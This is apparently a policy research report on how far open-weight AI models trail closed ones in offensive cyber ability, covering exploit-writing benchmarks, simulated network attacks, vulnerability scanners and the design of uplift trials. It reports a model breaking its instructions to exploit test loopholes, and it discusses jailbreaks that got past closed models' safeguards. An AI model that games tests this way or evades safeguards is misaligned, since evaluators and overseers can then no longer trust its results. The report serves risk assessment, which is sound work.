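The seven-month end of AISI's 4-to-7-month estimate comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 in these tests. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges. The two ends of the estimate therefore apply to different kinds of work, and an attacker who needs a model to run a whole operation should expect the longer lag. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

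AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so an attacker's costs could differ.

A cheaper model can partly make up for a lower success rate because an attacker can afford more attempts. Suppose that an attempt costs $15.17 and succeeds 6% of the time with one model, and costs $6.12 and succeeds 2% of the time with another. About $150 buys ten attempts with the first or 24 with the second. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's overall chance of success is 46% with the more expensive model and 38% with the cheaper one, a much smaller gap than the threefold difference per attempt. In practice, extra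 attempts help less than this, because a model that lacks a skill will fail every time and repeated failures against a live system may alert its owner. Still, evaluators who give each model the same number of attempts will tend to overstate how far a cheaper model sets back an attacker with a fixed budget.

Epoch published its own cyber estimate in October 2026. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had six to seven months earlier. The table compares the estimates.

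| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, daily average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 on release | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 on release | about 4 months |
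| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on release | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3, counting back from October | 6 to 7 months |

In the cyber rows, the lag appears to shrink until July and then grow, but most of that growth is the two months between GLM-5.3's announcement and the date from which its lag was measured. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, but Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August. They give it a score of 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Counting back from August gives a lag of between four and five months, close to what AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2 on its release.

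### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, when its latest general figure was four months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. No comparable series exists for biology, so a regulator who uses the cyber lag to assess the risk of biological weapons is guessing.

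The lag also depends on who the attacker is. The estimates in the table are for the best open-weight model, which usually needs expensive servers. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. For a lone amateur with a gaming computer, that figure is more relevant than four months.

Several problems with the tests bias the figures in known directions. Open-weight models look further behind than they are when evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and further training to draw out everything a model can do. A determined attacker may put in more effort than the evaluator did. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models as a result. Even small choices affect the scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with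 a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, although an attacker could remove it. That probably made little difference to the cyber results, because the model never refused on the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI checked.

Contaminated benchmarks have the opposite effect. If a public test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, or if the developer tunes the model to do well on that test, the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. CAISI's software results fit this pattern. On a well-known public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and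 78%. The public benchmark tests fixing reported bugs and the private one tests rewriting a program in another language, so contamination may not explain all of the wider gap. Still, a regulator who saw only the public result would have thought the models nearly equal.

A model can also inflate its score by taking shortcuts during the test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which the model broke its instructions to get answers right. In a separate evaluation, the model completed multi-stage attacks. A correct answer that depends on a loophole in the test is weak evidence about S, so evaluators need to read the records of what a model did as well as count its successes.

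Unreleased models also make the measured lag too short. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and the leading companies don't always release their best ones. A model that its developer withholds as too dangerous may therefore be missing from the index. The measured lag is then how far open-weight models are behind the best closed model that the public can use, but the regulator wants to know how far they are behind the better model that was withheld.

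Nobody has measured these errors well enough to say whether they cancel out. AISI expects its elicitation error to be small. Results on the private software benchmark suggest that contamination can be large, at least outside cyber.

### How much ability fits into four months

A lag in months doesn't measure how much closed models improved during those months. In early July 2026, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber, level with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview had appeared in the meantime and far outdone Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox test. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023.

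An attacker who used GLM-5.2 instead of Mythos Preview that month would therefore have been much less capable, at least on work of that kind. A one-year lag when progress is slow could leave a smaller gap in capability than a four-month lag when progress is fast. CAISI fits one straight line to the record-setting American models and another to the Chinese ones. These lines show the general direction but hide the sudden jumps that lead governments to restrict a model.

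Regulators therefore need to know both the gap in ability, which determines how large R − S is this month, and the gap in time, which suggests how many months that difference will last.

### How long one particular model stays ahead

The time gap is the less certain of the two because every estimate so far measures backward from an open-weight model. For a restriction, the question is instead how long an open-weight model takes to equal the closed model, counting from the day the closed model appeared.

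The two ways of counting can give quite different lags for the same pair of models. When Kimi K2.6 appeared in April 2026, closed models had passed its level five months earlier. But GPT-5, the closed model it had just overtaken, came out on 7 August 2025, so if someone had restricted GPT-5 on its release, it would have stayed ahead of the Kimi models for more than eight months. (Kimi K2.5 had fallen just short in January, scoring 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error.) GPT-5 stayed ahead that long partly because closed models made little progress on the index for three months after its release, and that pause shortens the lag when it is counted back from the open-weight model.

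Governments and developers restrict a model because it is well ahead of the others, so an average lag that includes many modest releases may understate how long it stays ahead. If outsiders can't use the model, rivals also can't train their own on its outputs, a shortcut known as distillation. But announcing the model shows rivals that its capabilities are achievable, which could shorten its lead.

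Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best test of these estimates so far. Epoch's three-month average lag implied that an open-weight model would match it by early July. AISI's figures for 2025 implied a match between October 2026 and February 2027. In July no tested open-weight model was close, and AISI said that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

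About five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it withheld the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic staff wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

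*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from two tests. On the first, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, so R − S had fallen to about 1.5 percentage points for an attacker who could run GLM-5.3. On the second, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

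The zeros help explain why nobody predicted this. By CAISI's formula, a model 800 points short of a task's difficulty has about a 1% chance of solving it, and one 1,200 points short has about a 0.1% chance. On 100 such tasks, both would probably score at or near zero, so a test that is too hard for current open-weight models can show that they are behind but gives little idea of how far.

It is less clear from other tests whether GLM-5.3 caught up. In October, six months after Anthropic's announcement, it was still 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart, is the same size. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on the index rest on only a few tests. Z.ai's own results against the newer Mythos 5 are mixed. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports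 scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 was far behind on ExploitBench.

Mythos Preview therefore kept a clear lead in building attacks for between four and five months, and a narrow lead on a broader measure for at least six. Both results are compatible with the 4 to 7 months that AISI published in July, but one success is weak evidence that a forecast is reliable. Mythos 5, which the June order covered, still led on one of Z.ai's two tests when GLM-5.3 appeared, but had already lost its lead on the other.

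A regulator can allow for this uncertainty by estimating, for each future month, the probability that an open-weight model will have caught up. Suppose attackers succeed 30% of the time with the restricted model and 20% with today's best substitute, and there is a 50% chance that a substitute as good as the restricted model will be out in five months. S for that month is then 25%, halfway between the two success rates. This avoids assuming that the restriction works perfectly until some date and then stops working all at once. Open models often close only part of the gap, as GLM-5.3 did, so a fuller calculation would also include some success rates between 20% and 30%.

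Epoch's October figure is already out of date, because closed models have kept improving. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 on its cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the general index in November. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into its best-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Unless a better open-weight model has come out since October, the cyber lag on Epoch's index has grown to about eight months. The longer lag makes restricting the newest closed models more valuable than the October figure implies, but it does not restore the value of restricting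 Mythos Preview.

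## Whether open models can do the same hacking tasks

A lag in months comes from a combined score, which doesn't show which parts of an attack an open-weight model can do. To break into a company through a new software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine) and work through the company's network to whatever is worth stealing. In tests during 2026, open-weight models came close to the best closed models at finding flaws. They were much worse at writing exploits until GLM-5.3 made up part of the difference, and they rarely completed a whole attack unaided.

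### Writing exploits for known flaws

The most detailed test of exploit writing is ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built around 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge. *ExploitBench* (2026) calls V8 a known hard target because of its built-in defences. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

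A program checks each exploit for 16 capabilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), explains the scale. At the bottom, the model only reaches the flawed code or crashes the engine. Further up, it can read and change memory, and then escape the barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the browser. At the top, it can run any code, which in a browser amounts to taking over a whole tab.

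A model's score is the percentage of capabilities it achieves across all the flaws. The total is 16 × 41 = 656, and a model can achieve many of these without finishing an exploit.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 scored 32%, or about five capabilities per flaw, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved full code execution, the top level, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

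A model with a true success rate of 7% would score 0 out of 41 about once in 20 tests, so Kimi K3's rate is probably below that. The best models' rate was 49%, so on tasks like these R − S was at least 40 percentage points for an attacker whose best substitute was Kimi K3. The gap looks much smaller in the scores for partial progress.

The evaluators switched off the closed models' filters for this test, so the 49% applies to someone with the kind of access Anthropic gives its vetted partners. For a public version, a regulator still has to allow for b, the fraction of attackers who get past the safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, but it refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose.

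Cheng and colleagues reported in May that Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws across two versions of the test. No other model, including the other closed ones, achieved it on any flaw under the same conditions.

### GLM-5.3's scores

In August, Z.ai published its own results for GLM-5.3 on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*. The table shows its ExploitBench scores beside those from the two government tests.

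| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 24% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | – | 32% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | – | – | 54.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 76.5% |
| Mythos 5 | – | – | 78.0% |

Z.ai lists the 78.0% under Fable 5, but eWeek and the security company FireCompass attribute it to Mythos 5. FireCompass found the explanation in a note to Anthropic's results.

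The columns come from different setups. CAISI rebuilt the test on its own software. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 three times on each flaw inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and credited it with a capability if any of the three runs achieved it. Pooling runs can raise a score a lot, because a model with a 40% chance of achieving something in one run has a 78% chance of achieving it at least once in three. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each have almost the same scores in the last two columns. This is weak support for Z.ai's method because its notes describe the setup only for GLM-5.3, so the other figures may come from elsewhere.

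A change of setup can reverse the order of two models. CAISI put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Opus 4.8, but in Anthropic's figures, as FireCompass reports them, Opus 4.8 led by 40% to 34%. So GLM-5.3's 54.4% and Mythos Preview's 57.2% don't by themselves show that the two models were about level. Anthropic's later test of both is better evidence, because the two models built complete attacks almost equally often.

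Z.ai did not publish how many of GLM-5.3's ExploitBench exploits were complete. Its results on ExploitGym are more useful for that, because this test gives no credit for partial progress. It covers hundreds of known flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the core of Linux, and a model succeeds only if it takes control of the target and retrieves a secret as proof. With six hours per task, the results on 869 tasks were:

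- GLM-5.2: 39 (4%)
- Kimi K3: 70 (8%)
- GLM-5.3: 130 (15%)
- Mythos 5: 247 (28%)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 (34%)

With Mythos 5 as the restricted model, R − S fell from 24 percentage points to 13 when GLM-5.3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the substitute. That is a large drop for one release, but Z.ai was testing its own model and does not explain how it obtained the closed models' results. Increasing the time per task from two hours to six did not close the remaining gap, as GLM-5.3 gained another 25 successes and Mythos 5 gained another 66.

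GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training. Axios reported that this training included practice at finding flaws in controlled environments. Anyone with Z.ai's skills and computers could in principle have done the same with GLM-5.2's weights from the day they came out. A state hacking unit might have managed this, but a ransomware gang probably could not have. Tse and colleagues proposed judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it. By that standard, S in June was higher than GLM-5.2's test scores suggested.

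### Attacking a whole network

AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a break-in at a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the chain, in April 2026.

With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best two closed models. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

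Small differences in per-step reliability greatly change the chance of completing an attack this long. If a model completes each step with probability p and cannot continue after a failure, its chance of completing all 32 is p³². That is about 3% at 90% per step and about 19% at 95%. By the same formula, Kimi K3's one success in ten implies a reliability of about 93% per step, and the closed models' six or seven in ten imply 98–99%. These models would score nearly the same on a test of single steps. This may partly explain why AISI found a longer lag on simulated networks than on short tasks.

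Recovering from mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. A model that gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its failures completes 95% of the steps. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which no publicly tested model had done by the end of 2025. It solved none of the harder tasks, which involved researching flaws in real targets. Irregular concluded that Kimi K3 lagged the best closed models more in reliability over long tasks than in basic security knowledge.

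The p³² formula assumes, unrealistically, that every step is equally hard. If that were true, Kimi K3 would have completed about 12 steps on average and the best closed models about 26, fewer than they did. Models more likely get through many steps easily and then get stuck on a few hard ones. AISI observed this with GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a skill it needed there or could not sustain such a long task.

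In either case, an attacker who can do the hard step can leave the rest to the model. Tests in which models work alone therefore underestimate S for skilled attackers. They are a better guide for beginners, who can't help when the model gets stuck. Beginners also gain little from the open-weight model's lower price (about $46 for a full run with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6), because repeated runs don't help much if they all stall at the same place.

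The Last Ones is also easier than most real targets. Nobody is watching for intruders, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks when someone directs it and gives it initial access. Every model would do worse against a well-defended bank, and these results don't show how much of the gap between the models would remain.

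Zero Energy, the network that both Astra models broke into, has stronger security and no deliberately built attack route. AISI has so far reported results on this network only for OpenAI's models, so we don't know how well an open-weight model would do.

### Finding flaws when someone points to the code

The gap is much smaller for finding flaws. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Even GLM-5.2, which scored 77.2% in Z.ai's table, was only seven points behind Mythos 5, compared with 54 points on ExploitBench.

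Scores on such tests depend heavily on how much information the model gets. noze's analysis of the release, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the older GPT-4.1 solved 3% of CyberGym tasks with the least information and 17% with the most. An April 2026 dispute about Mythos Preview was also largely about how much information a model gets.

Anthropic illustrated Mythos Preview's abilities with a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which let an outsider take complete control of certain servers, and a subtler 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD. Within days, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tried both on cheap models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he cut out the piece of code that contained each flaw, added some background, and asked eight models, most of them open-weight, to look for security problems.

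All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked it out in full, and another model labeled the code secure.

Fort also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible answers, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get round the main practical obstacle. Fort did not test whether their suggestions worked, and he acknowledged that his experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves. He argued that the system around a model matters more than the model, which is also the premise of the product AISLE sells.

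The FreeBSD flaw may have been a poor example of what only Mythos Preview could do. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, after FreeBSD disclosed the flaw in March, an outside team had already used the older Opus 4.6 to write two working exploits for it in about four hours.

### Finding flaws in a whole file

Critics of AISLE's test replied that pointing a model at the right code removes the hard part of the job. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, measured this effect in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models looked for the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in only the relevant function (a short, self-contained piece of the program). Three were closed, and Semgrep classed the other two as open-source. Each model had eight attempts at each version of the task.

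When given the whole file, the models reported the FreeBSD flaw as their main finding in 2 of 40 attempts, both by GPT-5.4. They did the same for the OpenBSD flaw in 1 of 40, by the Chinese model Qwen 3.6-plus. None gave a complete diagnosis. When given only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it and partly explained how it worked in all eight attempts, and Qwen did so in six.

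The critics were therefore right that AISLE had removed most of the difficulty. But Semgrep's results are weak evidence about open models in particular, because the closed models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also failed on the whole files. Semgrep used a plain instruction to find the vulnerability and counted an answer as a miss even if it identified another real flaw. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reached a more optimistic conclusion with the same two models, using a coding tool and a workflow that split the code into chunks.

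Shortly before Semgrep published its results, Fort tried to show that cheap models could also find flaws without anyone pointing them to the code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that goes through every file in a project. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, uses it to search for flaws, and then rechecks its own findings over several rounds.

GPT-OSS-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs on the file containing it, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b found it in two of three. Fort then scanned FreeBSD's entire core, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. The scan found previously unknown bugs, at least one of which FreeBSD's developers confirmed. All of his experiments together cost less than $100.

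This answers much of the criticism, since nobody told the scanner which file to look at. But it is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because Fort used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model, for the full scan. The open-weight models only had to find flaws in files he had already chosen. He did not report finding the subtler OpenBSD flaw again, and he expected the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws AISLE had found with its main system.

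Very small models may also fail to run such a workflow. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the programmer who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998 tried to find his own mistake with an open workflow. A small Qwen model could not run it, so he used GLM-5.1 on the servers of its developer, Z.ai. An amateur working alone on an ordinary computer could have the same problem.

Stronger open-weight models have since searched for flaws on a large scale. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. The total doesn't show how many flaws are serious or how many false reports Z.ai discarded.

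### What false alarms add

A model that reported a flaw in every piece of code would find all the real ones, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. After a reader raised this objection, Fort gave each of six models the original FreeBSD function three times and the repaired version three times. The models detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but they also reported it in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version, where it no longer existed. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

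Fort's scanner does better because it makes the model check its findings. Three open-weight models took both tests:

| | Found the real flaw | False alarm on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Function handed to the model | 9 of 9 runs | 4 of 9 runs |
| Scanner searching the file | 6 of 9 runs | 1 of 9 runs |

Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw. At the rates in the top row, a search of 1,000 functions would produce one real report and about 440 false ones. At the rates in the bottom row, it would produce about 110 false reports and have a two-in-three chance of finding the flaw. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than code that so closely resembles a known flaw, but real flaws are rare enough that false reports can still easily outnumber real ones.

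The bottom row also counts only false alarms about that one flaw, and a scanner can raise others in the same file. To check how many, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files in *System Over Model, Tested*, using two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Google's Gemma 4 31B ended with 30 findings it had marked as valid. The researcher compared all 30 with the code and found one real defect, which was not the flaw that Mythos Preview had made famous. GPT-OSS-20b ended with 21 findings, with much the same result.

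Both models missed the famous flaw on the first run, but Gemma found it in all 17 repeat scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's checks kept it in 11 of 14 further tries. The researcher then added a stage in which the model had to work out whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This filter cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5. When the researcher separately gave it the famous flaw, the filter kept that flaw every time. The whole project cost about $12.

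A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a small model can't find a flaw. An attacker can repeat the search for a few dollars and, unlike a company's security team, needs only one good result. But someone still has to check the findings. At an hour each, 30 findings would take a skilled person most of a working week, and a beginner might not be able to check them at all.

A model that can write exploits does much of this checking itself. As Semgrep notes, a working exploit shows that a finding is real, though a failed attempt does not prove that it is false. The closed models are better at writing exploits, so their searches for flaws are also more useful. Someone using a weaker open-weight model may have the same flaw on a list of findings without knowing which findings are real.

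### The flaws behind the June order

Anthropic made its own comparison in June, after the government acted on Amazon's report about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. CyberScoop reported that outside security experts, in a letter, also named the Kimi model among those that could reproduce the findings.

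This is good evidence that the reported jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the comparison, like AISLE's first test, started from flaws somebody had already found. Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model had, whether it told the models where to look, or how many false alarms they raised. It also tested only what the jailbreak had produced, which included one exploit demonstration and no attack on a whole network.

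Anthropic has since made a similar distinction in its safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that the company's next public model, Opus 5, is allowed to search source code for flaws, but filters still block it from writing exploits. This distinction is reasonable if open-weight models can already do much of the searching, although GLM-5.3 has weakened the case for blocking the easier exploits.

The June comparison has almost no bearing on the part of the order that covered Mythos 5. CAISI's July tests are more relevant, though they used the older Mythos Preview. That model scored 57% on ExploitBench and solved 66% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 21% and 39% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. Mythos 5 would probably have given an attacker who obtained it in July at least as large an advantage over GLM-5.2. An attacker who had only the jailbreak in Amazon's report would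 have gained almost nothing.

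## How to design a trial that measures uplift over a substitute

Most hacking tests measure what a model can do by itself. But R and S in the formula for harm prevented are the chances that a person succeeds with a particular model, and people misread a model's advice, overlook its mistakes and give up. A randomised trial measures these chances directly by giving similar people different tools, setting them the same task and counting how many in each group succeed. The usual trial compares AI with web search, so it doesn't show what an attacker would lose by switching to an open-weight model.

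### From recruitment to analysis

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that illustrates the steps. In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Before starting, they publicly registered the main outcome, which was whether a person finished three core tasks. Registration stops researchers from choosing whichever outcome looks best afterwards. They then recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI.

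An independent statistician used a program to randomly assign 76 people to web search and 77 to web search plus the leading closed models. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in talent and determination. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking competition without random assignment. About 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams, but the AI-assisted teams may have been more talented or determined to begin with.

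For eight weeks, Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the web group's laptops and phones. Four of its 76 members later admitted using AI occasionally. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from. In the main analysis, the researchers kept everyone in their assigned group and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not finishing. Excluding dropouts would make a tool look better than it is if it drives weaker participants away.

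### Why two groups are not enough

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 human uplift studies, 15 of which were randomised comparisons of AI with a control group. If the control group has only web search, this design doesn't measure R − S. The attackers in the earlier invented example succeed 6% of the time with web search, 20% with the best open-weight model and 30% with the restricted model. A trial of the restricted model against web search would find an uplift of 24 percentage points. It would find the same uplift if the open-weight model added nothing to web search or if it were as good as the restricted model, so R − S could be anything from 24 points to zero.

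Risk models can also lack a comparison with a substitute. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures uplift from a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. Subtracting one trial's result from another's isn't a safe way to estimate the difference between two models, because the participants, tasks and dates will differ too.

To answer the substitution question, researchers need four groups in the same trial, all with web search:

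- web search only
- the best open-weight model
- the restricted model with its safeguards
- the restricted model without its safeguards

Participants who get the restricted model should have the open-weight one too. A real attacker can switch to the open-weight model whenever a filter blocks him, and can use each model for what it does best.

In the table, the group with safeguards succeeds 22.5% of the time, because the safeguards stop three in four attackers from getting any advantage over the open-weight model.

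| Comparison | Difference in the example | Policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model against web search | 14 points | How much have open-weight models already added to the danger, and how much should go into defences? |
| Restricted model without safeguards against open-weight model | 10 points | How much would attackers gain if the weights leaked, a vetted partner misused its access or a jailbreak spread to everybody? |
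| Restricted model with safeguards against open-weight model | 2.5 points | Should the government stop the developer from offering the model to the public? |
| Restricted model without safeguards against the same model with them | 7.5 points | How much do the safeguards prevent, and how much are they worth to the public? |

For the June 2026 order, the comparison with safeguards would have applied to Fable 5 and the comparison without them to Mythos 5. Dividing 2.5 by 10 also gives b, the fraction of attackers who get past the safeguards. Keeping b separate lets the regulator update the estimate after a new jailbreak without running another trial. The measured b will probably be too low, because a few dozen volunteers are unlikely to find every jailbreak that an online community would.

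The group using the model without safeguards needs the developer's cooperation and a secure place to work. This is possible for at least some models, since participants in Hong and colleagues' study used models with their safety classifiers turned off.

### How many people each group needs

Researchers choose the size of a trial to control two kinds of error. At the 5% significance level, a trial of two equally good tools will wrongly report a difference one time in 20. With 80% power, a trial will detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a standard formula for the number of people, n, in each group. For success rates p₁ and p₂, it becomes

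n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect 10% against 20%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 people per group. Because the difference appears squared at the bottom, small differences are very expensive to detect:

| Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | about 72 |
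| 10% and 20% | about 196 |
| 5% and 7.5% | about 1,470 |

(Other approximations differ slightly. The one in *Statistical primer* gives about 75 for the top row.)

The four-group example shows why researchers prefer to compare AI with web search. Detecting the 24-point uplift over web search takes about 36 people per group. Detecting the restricted model's 10-point advantage over the open-weight model takes about 290, and detecting the 2.5-point advantage of the version with safeguards takes about 4,200. A trial is therefore least likely to settle the comparison that matters most for a public release. It is more practical to measure the 10-point gap in a trial, estimate b by testing the safeguards separately, and multiply the two.

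Real trials are much smaller than this. The median in Paskov and colleagues' sample was 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups and a 5% success rate in one group, a trial has 80% power only if the other group's success rate is at least about 23%.

The usual significance threshold may also be too lenient. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about what AI does, because early results set precedents for later work. That would raise the required sample from 196 people to about 333. Testing several comparisons also increases the chance of a false positive, so researchers should name the most important one in advance.

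Even a careful sample-size calculation can fail if researchers guess the success rates wrong. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, which required about 75 people per group. Only 5–7% of each group did. They later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, in this case a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. A pilot large enough to estimate the lowest success rate would have shown the problem earlier.

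A trial can get more information from each participant by testing them under more than one condition. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing software flaws, each participant solved two problems by hand and two with AI. Comparing participants with themselves removes much of the variation in skill, though they may carry over what they learned from the AI to later problems. Because the study concerns repairs, it also suggests how to test what defenders would gain from a restricted model, which a trial with only attackers would not measure.

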